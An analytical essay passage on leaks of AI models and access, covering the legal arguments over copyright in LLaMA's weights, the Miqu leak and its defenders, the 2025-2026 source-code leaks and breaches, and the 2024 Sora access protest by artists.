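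The affected user did send a counter-notice arguing that the material did not qualify for copyright, according to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, which summarises a Business Insider report. That argument matches the draft, but the user may have rewritten the draft or sent something else. GitHub put the material back, and Meta apparently took no further legal action. GitHub restores material automatically when the owner does not sue, so the outcome isn't a ruling on copyright. Meta may have doubted its claim or seen no point in suing over a script while the torrent was still running.

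The draft makes four arguments of uneven quality. The first is that LLaMA must be free because most of its training data was in the public domain. But Meta had called the data publicly available, not public domain, and much of it was under copyright, including most of Books3. A new work made from public-domain material can also have its own copyright, as a new translation of Homer does.

The draft also argues that LLaMA mainly learns facts and ideas, which copyright does not protect. That is correct about facts, but a history textbook is full of facts and its author still owns the wording. The argument works only if the weights contain nothing of Meta's that is comparable to that wording.

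The draft also says that the merger doctrine applies to LLaMA. Under this doctrine, copyright does not protect the expression of an idea that can be expressed in only one way, or in very few, because owning the expression would amount to owning the idea. The doctrine fits poorly, since training the same model again from a different random starting point produces different weights with much the same abilities.

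The strongest argument is the last one, that weights are functional and result from mathematical processes, not creative expression. Meta could answer that copyright covers computer programs, which are also functional. But copyright protects the choices programmers make when they write a program, and people don't write a model's weights.

The argument for mirroring weights is in tension with the argument for mirroring DeCSS. Touretzky and other defenders of DeCSS insisted that code was expression, whereas the counter-notice depends on the claim that the weights contain no expression of Meta's. Both claims can be true because free speech and copyright law use different tests, but a lawyer would have to be careful when making them together.

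### Who owns a set of weights

US courts do not appear to have decided whether copyright protects a model's weights. Two rulings on other subjects make it harder to argue that it does. In a 1991 case about a telephone directory, the Supreme Court held that copyright requires some creativity and that hard work alone is not enough. A developer therefore cannot claim copyright just because it spent millions on training. In a 2025 case about a picture that its owner said a machine had made by itself, a federal appeals court held that a copyrighted work must have a human author.

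A developer could reply that engineers make choices when they select the training data, design the network and adjust the settings. Photographers also leave much of the work to a machine, and they own their pictures because of choices about framing and light that a viewer can see in the result. A developer would have difficulty pointing to similar choices in the weights. The training program sets billions of numbers that no engineer chose or could have predicted, and altering the design to get a better test score looks more like engineering than authorship.

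Writers who sued Meta over its training data claimed that LLaMA was a "derivative work" of their books, meaning an adaptation like a film or a translation, according to Knowing Machines' *Kadrey v. Meta*. Winning on this point would have threatened Meta's own claim to the weights, because US law does not protect the parts of a work that use someone else's material unlawfully. The judge dismissed the claim in November 2023, seeing no way to regard the model as an adaptation of anyone's book. Meta later won on fair use, but that ruling, which BakerHostetler's *Kadrey v. Meta* summarises, concerned its right to train on the books and did not decide whether it owns the resulting model.

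European law has a separate right that rewards investment in building a database, but it seems a poor fit for model weights. It covers collections of independent items that a user can look up one at a time, such as entries in a directory, and a single weight has no meaning without the others.

Trade secret law is a better fit for model weights, as long as they stay secret. It protects information that is valuable because competitors do not have it, provided that the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company can share the information without losing protection if the recipients promise to keep it confidential. With LLaMA, a court would have had to look at what the researchers promised and how carefully Meta vetted them, which is what the senators were asking about. A developer that keeps its weights on its own servers would have a much easier case.

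The right that a developer relies on also determines whom it can pursue once the weights are out:

| Right | What the developer must show | Whom it reaches after a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Someone agreed to terms and broke them | The approved recipient, but not strangers who download the file |
| Trade secret | The weights were valuable and secret, and someone took or disclosed them improperly | The leaker, and perhaps early recipients who knew where the file came from |
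| Copyright | The weights contain a human author's original expression | Anyone who copies the file without permission or a defence such as fair use |

A leaker in llamanon's position could therefore face a strong claim even if weights have no copyright. The claim against Presser would be weaker. He knew that Meta had intended the link for somebody else, but the torrent had been public for more than a day when he built the mirror, and thousands of people were already downloading it, so it would be hard to argue that he had revealed a secret. A California court threw out the injunction against Andrew Bunner over DeCSS for a similar reason.

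Copyright is the only one of these rights that would still apply to the weights wherever they were shared. It is also the only one that the DMCA's takedown procedure covers, so a company that wants GitHub to remove weights quickly has to claim copyright in them, even if the claim is doubtful.

Doubtful legal claims can still work, because most people who receive a legal notice comply. AI Productivity's *Meta Sends Legal Notice to Heretic, an Open-Source LLM Project* describes a more recent notice to a small project that works with models on people's own computers. The project has not fully disclosed what Meta alleged, but the dispute is probably about the licence for the openly released Llama models. AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* reports that Heretic removed its altered versions of Llama from every repository it controlled. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford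 likewise withheld the weights of Alpaca, their model built on LLaMA, while they talked to Meta. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from that month, called it ironic that bad actors would use the leaked model while conscientious researchers would respect Meta's copyright.

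## Miqu and other leaked models whose admirers supplied the ideology

Like llamanon, the person who leaked Miqu gave no known reason, but strangers soon offered several. On or about 28 January 2024, an account called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a language model, miqu-1-70b, to Hugging Face, and somebody posted a link on 4chan the same day. According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, the model matched or beat the best open-weight model from the French company Mistral in most early tests and was second only to OpenAI's GPT-4 on one benchmark.

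Some people suspected that Mistral itself had leaked the model, since the company had a habit of releasing models by torrent with little explanation. VentureBeat quoted a machine learning scientist who wondered whether "miqu" stood for "MIstral QUantized." On 31 January Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked an old model. Mistral had built it on Meta's openly released Llama 2 so that it could start work quickly with a few customers. The main training had finished the previous September, on the day Mistral released its first public model.

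Mensch added that the leaked copy was quantised and watermarked. Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, as in llamanon's guide for LLaMA, and makes the model somewhat less accurate. A watermark is a hidden pattern that lets an owner recognise a copy.

Miqu's 70 billion weights would fill about 140 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each. Miqu Dev posted three compressed versions of between 25 and 49 gigabytes, small enough for a well-equipped hobbyist to run at home. Another user, 152334H, expanded the model back into the 16-bit format. This couldn't restore the accuracy lost in compression, but it made the model easier to retrain and combine with other models.

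The watermark didn't prevent the leak. A watermark can help an owner trace a copy, but it can deter only someone who knows about it and expects to be punished. Mensch did not say whether the watermark had led Mistral to the customer, or whether the employee knew about it.

Mistral could have sent takedown notices, as Meta did. Mensch instead suggested an edit to the model's page, titled "Might consider attribution." VentureBeat called this a comment, but the file history of miqudev's *miqu-1-70b* shows a proposed change to the page, which Miqu Dev could accept or reject. The Decoder took it as a joke. The files were still up about ten months later. Mensch may have thought the model was too old to fight over, or that the fight was already lost. Mistral also had a reputation for openness to protect. Some of Miqu's defenders treated his good humour as close to consent, but it wasn't consent,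 since he called the release a leak.

### What the leaker wrote

Miqu Dev's own description of the model, *Create README.md*, is 17 lines long and almost entirely technical. It gives the format for questions, which it identifies as Mistral's, and the settings Miqu Dev had tested. In one line, written in capitals, Miqu Dev warns users not to change a particular setting. The only hint of a plan is the phrase "First model in the potential series." The description doesn't mention who trained the model, why it was now public, or whether anyone had a right to it.

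A hobbyist might attach the same note to a model of their own, but it does suggest that the writer had used Miqu and wanted strangers to get good results from it, much as llamanon's guide did for LLaMA. When myzz, in *455*, proposed a meaningless one-line edit to the page, Miqu Dev closed it on 4 February without comment. Whoever ran the account was therefore still active four days after Mensch's statement and could easily have explained the leak. Silence was also prudent, because anything more personal might have helped the customer identify its employee.

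Mensch's word "over-enthusiastic" is therefore the closest thing to a stated motive, and it came from the company whose model was leaked. The word is vague, since the employee might have been enthusiastic about Mistral, about showing off an impressive model, or about free information. It also suited a company that wanted to treat the leak lightly.

### The argument over removal

The ideology appeared in a Hugging Face discussion titled *Ethical issue(s)*, which began after Mensch's statement. A user asked the site to remove Miqu unless its author explained by a deadline where it had come from. The user wanted to respect Mistral's contributions to open source, and feared "a dangerous precedent" that would discourage other organisations from sharing models on the site. Stella Biderman had objected to the LLaMA leak on much the same grounds. Both objections came from within the open-source camp,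 which depends on companies continuing to think that sharing is safe.

The request invited Miqu Dev to answer, but only other people replied. In the longest reply, a commenter wrote that Miqu stood for "open access to knowledge, the democratization of ai" and called keeping it online "a digital middle finger" to the idea of companies locking such technology away. The commenter argued that people could take the model apart, learn from it, and perhaps build something better or more ethical. Some might misuse it, the commenter conceded, but "we don't ban cars because someone might decide to drive like a maniac." The commenter also thought it pointless to chase the model because it was already out.

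The point about research is the strongest, because outsiders with the weights could do things that Mistral's customers had presumably agreed not to do. The car comparison is weaker than it looks, because states license drivers, require insurance and order recalls, and none of those controls exists for a file that anyone can copy. Like Presser's claim about LLaMA, the claim that the model was already out can't justify the original leak. The same commenter conceded that using a leak was "not playing by the rules" and listed "the sheer thrill" of having the model among its attractions, which is a quite different kind of reason.

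It is hard to know how seriously to take this. The comment's many metaphors resemble a chatbot's prose, and the next substantial reply agreed with it in a parody of chatbot role-play, in which the writer claimed to be biting a lip while typing. A sincere believer might still have had a chatbot draft the case, or written it in that style for fun.

Most of the other defenders offered no theory. One replied "no." Another passed on a suggestion to "report your ethical considerations to my download folder." Several promised to seed the model by torrent or upload it again if the site took it down. One person asked the staff to contact Mistral before deleting anything, because the company seemed not to care. Someone who thought Mistral had no right to restrict the model would not have needed to appeal to its wishes. Another, who claimed neither to condemn nor to condone the leak, said that Llama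 2 would not exist without the leak of LLaMA, a causal claim that needs separate evidence.

Objections had little effect. A week later, BarraHome filed a second report, titled *Ethical issue(s)*, complaining that 152334H's expanded version was "Stolen from Mistral." BarraHome closed the report the same day, and nobody had replied.

### How a justification attaches to a leak

A user called wolfram, who made new models out of Miqu, gave a more considered defence. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and wolfram built a larger model by stacking three overlapping blocks of Miqu's layers, which increased the total from 80 to 120. On the model's page, *miqu-1-103b-GGUF*, wolfram first joked that nobody should use it because it contained leaked weights, then added two serious notes.

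In the note on licensing, which begins "What I know," wolfram states as fact that nobody can own weights, because a machine produces them. This legal theory is contested, and the draft counter-notice for LLaMA had included a similar argument the year before.

In the note on ethics, which begins "What I believe," wolfram argues that all generative AI exists only because companies trained it on human work, most likely without express consent, so it is fair for the public to have free access to the result. Unlike Brian Harvey with his Logo program, wolfram was rejecting someone else's claim to the work.

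The Miqu leak looked harmless largely because Miqu was an old model that Mistral had already improved on, and the company had let the leak go. But wolfram mentions neither fact in the ethical argument, which applies to "all generative AI." It would therefore also cover a model that a company had just finished, or one that a company was holding back because it was dangerous. Someone able to copy such a model could use the argument unchanged to justify leaking it.

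But wolfram didn't always make this argument. The page for *miquliz 120b GGUF*, another of wolfram's Miqu combinations, carries only a warning that the model rests on a "leaked asset" with no licence and that people use it at their own risk. Evidently wolfram was willing to pass on leaked weights with or without a public argument for doing so, though this doesn't show that the belief was insincere. On the 103b page, wolfram also credited Mistral and urged readers to use the company's newer official models, which suggests that wolfram didn't see the company as an enemy.

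People who use a leaked file often need a justification more than the leaker does. Miqu Dev could post the model under a throwaway name and say nothing. Someone who builds on it wants credit, answers comments, and has a page that the host might delete, so they have to explain themselves. Because they put the explanation beside the file, it reaches everyone who comes to download it. The next person tempted to leak a model can then find a ready-made argument, a precedent that seems to have ended well, and people promising to keep copies available.

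There is evidence for only part of this. Miqu's defenders cited LLaMA as a precedent, and wolfram, at least, appears to have borrowed a legal theory from it. But no later leaker is known to have cited Miqu. If one did, the borrowed words could be a sincere reason or an excuse of the kind Sykes and Matza described.

### Stable Diffusion and NovelAI

Two image generators had leaked before LLaMA. In August 2022, a copy of Stable Diffusion's weights reportedly appeared on 4chan when Stability AI was already sharing them with researchers and was about to publish them. AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* dates the leak to 17 August and records that 4chan users made pornographic deepfakes of celebrities with the model. Stability AI released the weights itself on 22 August.

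Information-freedom ideology explains little about this leak, because the company had already decided to let everyone have the model. At most, the leak gave the public access a few days early. The leaker may have wanted to get the model out before its official release, as warez groups compete to do, but the actual reason is unknown.

NovelAI, a subscription service for writing stories and generating pictures, had a more serious loss that October. Somebody broke into its code repositories, and its source code and image models soon spread by torrent. NovelAI had built its image generator by training Stable Diffusion further, largely on anime pictures, and kept the improved version for paying customers. Stable Diffusion's licence allowed this. A follower of Stallman might still object, but the intruder isn't known to have raised that objection or any other. People who already had Stable Diffusion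 at home didn't need an ideological reason to want the leaked model, because it let them make better anime pictures and stop paying.

### Leaks and exposures in 2025 and 2026

More recent incidents have mostly involved source code and internal documents. None of those in the table is known to have made a finished model's weights public. AI companies may be guarding their weights better, and hobbyists also have less reason to want stolen models now that good open-weight ones are available.

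| What outsiders obtained | When | How | Reason given by those responsible | Who argued for openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suno's source code and customer data | November 2025 | Break-in | Enjoyment of hacking | Not the hacker |
| Anthropic's draft documents | March 2026 | Accident | None, since nobody intended it | Nobody prominent |
| Source code of Anthropic's Claude Code | March 2026 | Accident | None, since nobody intended it | Some commentators and users |
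| Mercor's internal data | Reported April 2026 | Break-in | Extortion | Not the hackers |
| Use of Anthropic's Mythos model | April 2026 | Deliberate, through a contractor's access | Curiosity | Not the group |
| Mistral's source code | May 2026 | Break-in | Money | Not the hackers |

Anthropic had two accidental leaks within a week. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 26 March that the details were in an unsecured data store. On 31 March, the company shipped an update to Claude Code, its programming tool, that included an internal debugging file. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) noted that this was the tool's second leak in just over a year. Fortune (2026) reported that the file exposed about 1,900 source files but no model weights, and quoted a spokesperson who blamed "human error."

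Nobody leaked the code on purpose, so only the people who copied it could have had a motive. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that GitHub disabled more than 8,100 repositories after Anthropic sent takedown notices, about 20 times as many as in the network around Presser's LLaMA script.

Their published reasons were mostly practical. Kilo's *Claude Code Source Leak*, a timeline by a company that also makes coding tools, describes a commentator who argued that people could easily have found and fixed the code's faults if it had always been on GitHub. A Reddit user claimed to have used the leaked source to fix a bug that was rapidly consuming paid usage. In the largest Reddit discussion, people wanted to learn how to build similar tools around models on their own computers. Levy made the same open-source argument about *Spacewar*.

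Criminals, by contrast, have used free release as a threat. In May 2026 a group called TeamPCP stole about 450 repositories from Mistral, including code for training and testing models. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reported that the group wanted about $25,000 and would give everything away if it found no buyer. Mistral confirmed a breach but said its core systems and user data were unaffected. OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026) lists damage to intellectual property as the main harm.

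If TeamPCP had carried out the threat, the public would have received the same files an idealist might have leaked, so leaking files for free is weak evidence of a belief in free information. In September someone again offered Mistral code for sale. The company denied a new breach, and Amir (2026), in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*, thought the material looked a lot like the material from May.

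Fortune (2026) reported that the extortion group Lapsus$ posted samples of data it claimed to have taken from Mercor, a startup that helps train AI models. The samples included what appeared to be internal messages, and the group claimed to have up to four terabytes in all, including source code. Such samples show a victim that the threat is real.

A different group then used information from the Mercor theft to reach Mythos, which Anthropic had restricted to about 40 companies because it was good at finding security flaws. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that members of a private Discord chat gained access on the day of the announcement. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed where the model was from what it had learned of Anthropic's habits. A security executive told Quiroz-Gutierrez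 that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, so somebody was bound to leak it.

Despite the headline, the group did not open Mythos to the public. Its members used the model themselves and demonstrated it to Bloomberg. A source told the news agency that they were interested in playing with new models, according to VKTR. The contractor was in much the same position as the insiders Swartz's manifesto addressed, and the group had access to a model more valuable than any journal archive, but it kept that access private. Sharing it widely would also have made Anthropic more likely to notice and cut it off. Unauthorised access need not lead to publication in other cases either. *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) describes an intrusion by people who find such weaknesses professionally.

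The Suno hack has the best claim of these incidents to have revealed something the public ought to know. Record companies had sued Suno, which makes an AI music generator, for training on their songs. A hacker calling themselves ellie.191 passed Suno's source code to journalists, and 404 Media's *Hack Reveals Suno AI Music Generator Scraped YouTube, Deezer, and Genius* described the code. Notes in one file listed nine collections of audio that add up to about 382,000 hours, or more than 43 years. Suno had already admitted in court to training on essentially all the decent-quality music files on the open internet, but the code showed which sites it had used and supported the industry's accusation that it had taken songs directly from YouTube.

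The Suno hacker's own explanation was "I like to hack anything and everything." Others could justify the hack by saying that musicians deserved to know, and The Next Web's *A hack just showed how Suno’s AI music was really built* presented it in roughly those terms, writing that the hacker had "opened the black box."

The hacker also took customer data that wasn't needed to show where Suno got its music, which fits that explanation better. Have I Been Pwned's *Suno* (2026), an entry in a public register of data breaches, counts more than 55 million email addresses, along with tens of thousands of purchase records that included names and physical addresses. Suno, however, told reporters that the breach had compromised no sensitive personal information, according to *A hacker accessed Suno source code* (Holt, 2026).

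## The Sora access leak of November 2024

On 26 November 2024, artists opened OpenAI's video model Sora to the public and published an open letter explaining why. Within hours, some of them had added their names. Their motives therefore require less guesswork than those of llamanon or Miqu Dev. In the letter, they complained that OpenAI was using them as unpaid testers and as advertising. They also wrote about openness, but more briefly and mildly than Miqu's admirers had.

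### A web page connected to OpenAI's servers

In February 2024, OpenAI first showed Sora, a model that turned written descriptions into short videos. By November it had not released the model, but it had given hundreds of artists free early access. The protesters put the number at about 300.

Sora ran on OpenAI's servers, and outside software could reach it through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. Each request had to include credentials showing that the sender had permission. On the morning of the leak, an account called PR-Puppets published a Hugging Face page where anyone could type a description of a video. The developer Tibor Blaho read the page's code and found that it sent requests to OpenAI's API using fixed credentials, according to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024). The credentials presumably came from the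 early-access programme, so OpenAI's servers would have treated a stranger's request as a tester's, made the video and sent it back.

Sora's weights did not leave OpenAI. Some coverage was unclear about this, and Artnet reported that the artists had leaked Sora's code. But PR Puppets' Hugging Face profile lists only a single web application, with no models or datasets. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*, pointed out that a leak of the code and weights would have been much more devastating. The page's code did reveal a few details, such as a faster "turbo" version and some preset visual styles.

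The page went up at about 8:30 am Eastern time, according to *OpenAI is at war with its own Sora video testers*, an Ars Technica report reposted by l33tdawg (2024). TechCrunch's *OpenAI’s Sora video generator appears to have leaked* noted that the page had stopped working by 12:01 pm. The artists said it was up for three hours. Visitors made 217 videos in that time, according to a count the artist Jake Elwes later published. Clips were at most 10 seconds long, so the leak produced no more than about 36 minutes of footage.

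Every clip needed time on OpenAI's processors, so long queues formed and the page slowed as more people joined, whereas a torrent usually gets faster. OpenAI could also shut the page easily, and did so by suspending early access for all the artists in the programme, most of whom had played no part in the protest.

### OpenAI's reply and the end of Sora

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that hundreds of artists had helped the company choose which features and safeguards to work on first. The company said that participation was voluntary, that nobody had to give feedback or use the tool, and that it would keep supporting artists through grants, events and other programmes. It told TechCrunch that testers only had to use Sora "responsibly" and not share confidential details during development, but it did not explain what counted as responsible or confidential.

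About two weeks later, OpenAI released Sora to paying customers. Most of them could not make videos of people at first because the company was still watching for misuse, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI releases AI video generator Sora but limits how it depicts people* (2024). The programme for artists continued after the protest. In a talk on the OpenAI forum, the makers of a short film chosen for Sora Selects, a screening in New York, said they were "extremely grateful" to be working with the company again.

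OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) announced a more capable model that September, along with an app in which people could put themselves into short videos. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that OpenAI said on 24 March 2026 it would close Sora, which was using a lot of computing power when every leading AI company was short of it. Field's *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (2026) added that the product had not earned enough to justify that use, and that people in the industry thought it had fallen behind its competitors. According to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, the website and app closed on 26 April, and API access was set to end on 24 September. The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* has since reported that the company may bring it back.

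Unlike the people who downloaded LLaMA, those who used the Sora page in 2024 had no copy of the model they could still run after OpenAI closed the product.

### The open letter, claim by claim

Elwes, Akten and colleagues, in *DEAR CORPORATE AI OVERLORDS*, greet the company with a face made of punctuation marks that is raising both middle fingers. Without the decoration and the signatures, the letter is roughly 375 words long. Sorted by subject, it divides like this:

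| Subject | Words | What the artists wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid work | 87 | Hundreds test Sora for nothing, and a few win a screening |
| Use of artists for publicity | 62 | The programme is "art washing" and advertising |
| Control over publishing | 13 | OpenAI must approve every video before a tester shares it |
| The programme in general | 27 | They disagree with how OpenAI has run it and how Sora is developing |
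| Access for everyone | 26 | The public should get to try what about 300 artists could |
| Hopes for OpenAI | 25 | It should become more open and friendlier to artists |
| Open-source tools | 65 | Artists should use them, or train models of their own |
| Appeal to toolmakers | 41 | They should offer a path to real expression, with fair pay |
| Greeting and disclaimer | 31 | The artists are not against AI in art |

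Complaints about OpenAI's treatment of testers fill the first four rows, about half of the text. Adding the closing appeal for fair pay brings grievance to about 60 percent. Word counts are a crude measure, but the order of the text is consistent with them, since the artists mention giving something to the public only after their complaints about pay, publicity and control.

The artists contrasted their free labour with OpenAI's $150 billion valuation. OpenAI's answer that participation was voluntary doesn't contradict them, because voluntary work can still be unpaid. In Domus' *We tested Sora, the AI that creates videos with ChatGPT* (2024), a tester who did not join the protest conceded that the prizes in OpenAI's internal contest, around $1,500, were low. But he said he had entered by choice, nobody had required him to report bugs, and he had gained a head start over other professionals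 as well as travel at OpenAI's expense. He called it "a good deal." He and the protesters roughly agree about what OpenAI paid but disagree about whether early access and exposure are adequate compensation. An artist who is already well known may reasonably value exposure less.

The accounts conflict on whether testers needed OpenAI's approval to publish. According to the letter, OpenAI had to approve every output before a tester could share it, but the artist in Domus wrote that he was free to publish what he made as long as he respected intellectual property rights. The rules may have changed over time or differed between testers. OpenAI's published reply did not address the point. OpenAI also banned sharing confidential details without defining them, which could easily have left testers unsure whether a video counted.

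Demanding to be allowed to publish your own videos is different from demanding that OpenAI publish its model. Someone who strongly believes in copyright could make the first demand without contradicting themselves.

"Art washing" means using artists to improve a company's image. The artists had joined as testers and "creative partners," and they came to believe that OpenAI mainly wanted them to show the world that Sora was useful to artists. This belief has decent support. OpenAI had already published films that artists and directors made with Sora, and the contest existed to produce more. The dissenting tester doesn't really dispute this belief either, since he lists the publicity among the benefits to himself. But he denies that he had any duty to promote the company, and says he would have refused to take part if he had.

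The artists come closest to information-freedom ideology in a single sentence, where they say they are releasing the tool so that everyone can try what about 300 people had been offered. Like the *Guerilla Open Access Manifesto*, the sentence starts from a privilege held by a few insiders and extends it to everyone else. But the artists do not claim a duty to share, and they do not ask other testers to open up the models they can access.

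The leakers wrote in their letter that they hoped OpenAI would become "more open, more artist friendly," but they did not say what "open" meant. It could mean publishing Sora's weights, admitting more testers, or being franker about the terms. They did not argue that OpenAI had no right to keep the model to itself.

The artists gave longer and more definite advice on open-source tools. They named four video generators that anyone could download (CogVideoX, Mochi 1, LTX Video and Pyramid Flow) and praised such tools as free from gatekeeping and commercial interests. Their support for open-source software is sincere enough, but it is a weak argument for leaking, because the public has less need of Sora if good tools are already free to download. Their advice also matches Stallman's choice to leave the proprietary program alone and use something else.

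The demand for fair pay is compatible with the belief that useful information should be free to copy, though there is some tension between them. Wozniak said in 1984 that information should be free but your time should not, and most of the letter is about the artists' time.

### Elwes's statement and the anonymous hacktivist

On 9 December, Elwes published a statement on a new website that collected responses to the leak. Elwes opens with the reciprocity argument, asking why OpenAI's property should be off limits if artists' property is not. The argument is much more prominent here than in the original November letter, where the phrase "training data" occurs once, in a list of four things that artists are not. In the statement, training data comes first among the forms of exploitation that the protest opposed, ahead of research work and publicity.

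Elwes helped to organise the protest, so the statement is better evidence of motive than anything an admirer wrote. It is still one person's account, given two weeks later and after a good deal of press attention. The grievance about training data may well have been there from the start, since artists had been complaining about it for years. The November letter was about the testing programme and was not the obvious place to raise that grievance, but it is not evidence that the grievance motivated the whole group.

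The opening question also describes the leak a little loosely, because nobody copied Sora. For three hours, the public used it on OpenAI's machines through shared access, without the company's permission.

The website's acknowledgements credit the letter to a collective, "facilitated by an anonymous hacktivist and Jake Elwes." A hacktivist uses hacking for political ends, so at least one central figure may have come from the tradition that runs through DeCSS and Swartz, but the word is evidence of little else. "Facilitated" might mean writing the page's code, supplying the credentials or only organising the drafting, and the acknowledgements concern the letter, not the software. If this person did build the page, they made the leak possible, and their reasons are less well known than those of anyone else involved.

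It is also unclear how many of those involved were testers. The letter lists 17 named artists and groups and describes them, along with some anonymous signatories, as Sora testers. The opening of a Washington Post story, reproduced in OODA Loop's *OpenAI hits pause on video model Sora after artists leak access*, also refers to about 20 artists with access. Data Phoenix wrote only that the group included at least two members of the programme. Two of the named co-editors, Joe Parslow and Hugo Crick-Furman, are not among the named signatories. The group published no names at first and added them during the day, so some people may have signed after others had already carried out the protest.

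More than 600 people had signed the letter by the next day, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI’s Sora reportedly leaked by protesting artists* (2024). The artists had invited anyone who agreed with it to sign, so the signatures show sympathy for the complaint but are weak evidence of who leaked Sora or why.

### Disagreement among the artists

The protesters were about 20 of the 300 people in the programme. Engadget's *OpenAI suspends access to Sora video generation tool after artists protest* reported that the musician André Allen Anjos, another tester, said their position did not reflect the views of most artists involved. He had no way to survey them, and testers who valued their access had a reason to keep any complaints quiet. Still, nobody has produced evidence of wider support inside the programme.

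The tester who wrote in Domus would not endorse the protest, even though he held the open-source ideology more firmly than the letter expresses it. He believed that all generative AI should be open source, free for anyone to use and modify. He wanted legislators to support public, open AI, and thought Europe should have exempted open-source projects from copyright obligations. But he thought OpenAI's terms were fair, and he could not afford to follow the advice to switch to open-source tools. Running open-source video models at a professional level takes expensive hardware and technical skill, so for many artists giving up commercial tools would mean giving up AI. For him, the cheapest practical way to make a video was a month or two of Sora at $200 a month.

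He favoured open models but did not leak, which shows that a person can support openness without leaking. The people who did leak wrote mostly about how OpenAI had treated them. In their letter, they had already conceded his practical point that not everyone has the equipment or skill to run open-source models, but they had no solution beyond asking toolmakers to listen.

The essay collection on Elwes's website includes some dissent. Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction's *Anonymous #4*, credited only to "anon guests," compares the protest with the LLaMA torrent and calls it a big deal that was never going to be a "checkmate" against OpenAI. The essay questions whether the artists were really fixing bugs and describes their work as closer to marketing, since their job was to show that the model could produce something interesting. It favors bringing artists into development earlier, with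 more resources and a real say in the technology.

They also urge artists to let the argument over training data cool down, calling it a distraction from "the more important issue of model and infrastructure ownership." This is nearly the opposite of Elwes's opening question on the same website. A company could pay for every picture it trained on and every hour of testing and still decide alone who may use the model, at what price and for how long.

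By that standard the leak achieved very little, because OpenAI kept ownership of the model and the servers and shut the page by midday. The comparison with LLaMA also needs qualifying, because publishing weights takes away part of an owner's control over a model but leaves the owner with its data centres. The essay's point about ownership is therefore a better argument for leaking weights than for leaking access, and a better one still for building publicly owned models. The essay recommends neither kind of leak.

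Jianwei Xun's *Visible Resistance*, another essay in the collection, makes the most enthusiastic case that the protest advanced openness. It calls the release of the tool "ethically necessary" and presents the advice on open-source software as a sophisticated form of resistance that would democratise the technology without trying to stop it. It argues that the real struggle is between centralised and distributed control of systems that generate reality. A note at the end describes Xun as a cultural analyst and philosopher, and the author of the book *Hypnocracy*.

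Xun does not exist. Limón (2025), in *Jianwei Xun, the supposed philosopher behind the hypnocracy theory, does not exist*, reported that the Italian essayist and editor Andrea Colamedici had created the book on hypnocracy with two AI platforms, as an editor at the magazine *L'Espresso* had revealed. The report covers only the book, so it does not establish who or what wrote the essay about Sora, or whether the artists knew Xun was invented. The essay's argument could still be sound, but the essay is not evidence of what any artist believed. Without it, the collection loses its most sweeping ideological interpretation of the leak.

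Marc Rotenberg, an outsider who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy in Washington, made a simpler version of the argument that day. He told Goldman that the leak was "deeply ironic" because OpenAI had begun as a company whose research was open to all. He thought anyone who held to that original mission would celebrate what the artists had done. The artists did not make this argument, although it was an obvious one given OpenAI's name.

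### What the protesters gave up

Elwes wrote that the group had decided to "burn their tokens," forfeiting their access to Sora and to any future OpenAI programme. An invitation from a leading developer is valuable to artists who work with AI, and the named signatories were unlikely to get another. People who only wanted to use Sora had reason to keep quiet, so the sacrifice is fair evidence that the complaints were sincere.

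The leakers turned out to have given up about two weeks of exclusive access to something that anyone could soon buy. The dissenting tester pointed out that they had used it for free for months and left only weeks before the release. But in their letter they referred only to "a possible public release," and OpenAI had been putting it off all year, so they may have expected to give up more.

They also took a legal risk. Tech.co's *Artists Leak OpenAI Sora Model in Protest at “Unpaid Labor”* (2024) reported that a non-disclosure agreement limited what Anjos could say, and suggested that the protesters might have signed one too. If so, sharing their credentials publicly could well have broken it. The risk was greatest for whoever supplied the credentials, and the page may have needed only one working set. Signing the letter was much safer, because it was only public criticism. OpenAI is not known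 to have sued anybody.

The collective would not tell Artnet whether it feared repercussions. It also declined to say whether it would still object to gatekeeping if OpenAI released Sora to everyone, and referred the reporter to the letter, which does not settle the question.

The protest brought its named participants international press coverage, and the anonymous essay lists "some PR value for the artists involved" among the protest's by-products. Other testers had their access suspended although they had not agreed to the protest. The essay also records critics' worry that companies would be warier of giving artists access in future.

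## What the leaks did for the public and what harm followed

The LLaMA leak had the largest known effects of any model leak so far, so it is the best test of the claim that leaking a model benefits the public. Within a month, programmers had run LLaMA on laptops and trained it into passable chatbots for a few hundred dollars. The leak made some of this work possible, though some of the best-known projects did not depend on it.

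### What people built on LLaMA

Georgi Gerganov, a programmer in Sofia, released llama.cpp on 10 March 2023, about a week after the leak. His program compresses each weight to 4 bits, which shrinks the smallest LLaMA from about 14 gigabytes to 3.5, so it fits on an ordinary laptop. Willison, in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, described thousands of hackers starting to work out what they could do with such a model on their own hardware. By 22 March, versions were running on smartphones and on the Raspberry Pi, a tiny hobbyist computer (Hackaday, 2023). Willison (2026) still finds it hard to overstate Gerganov's influence on people who run models at home.

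It is unclear where Gerganov got his copy of LLaMA. But llama.cpp contains no weights, so everyone who used it had to get them elsewhere. The New York Times (2023) reported that Meta gave LLaMA to 4,000 outside researchers and soon had more than 100,000 requests. Most of the people who made llama.cpp popular must have used the leaked files.

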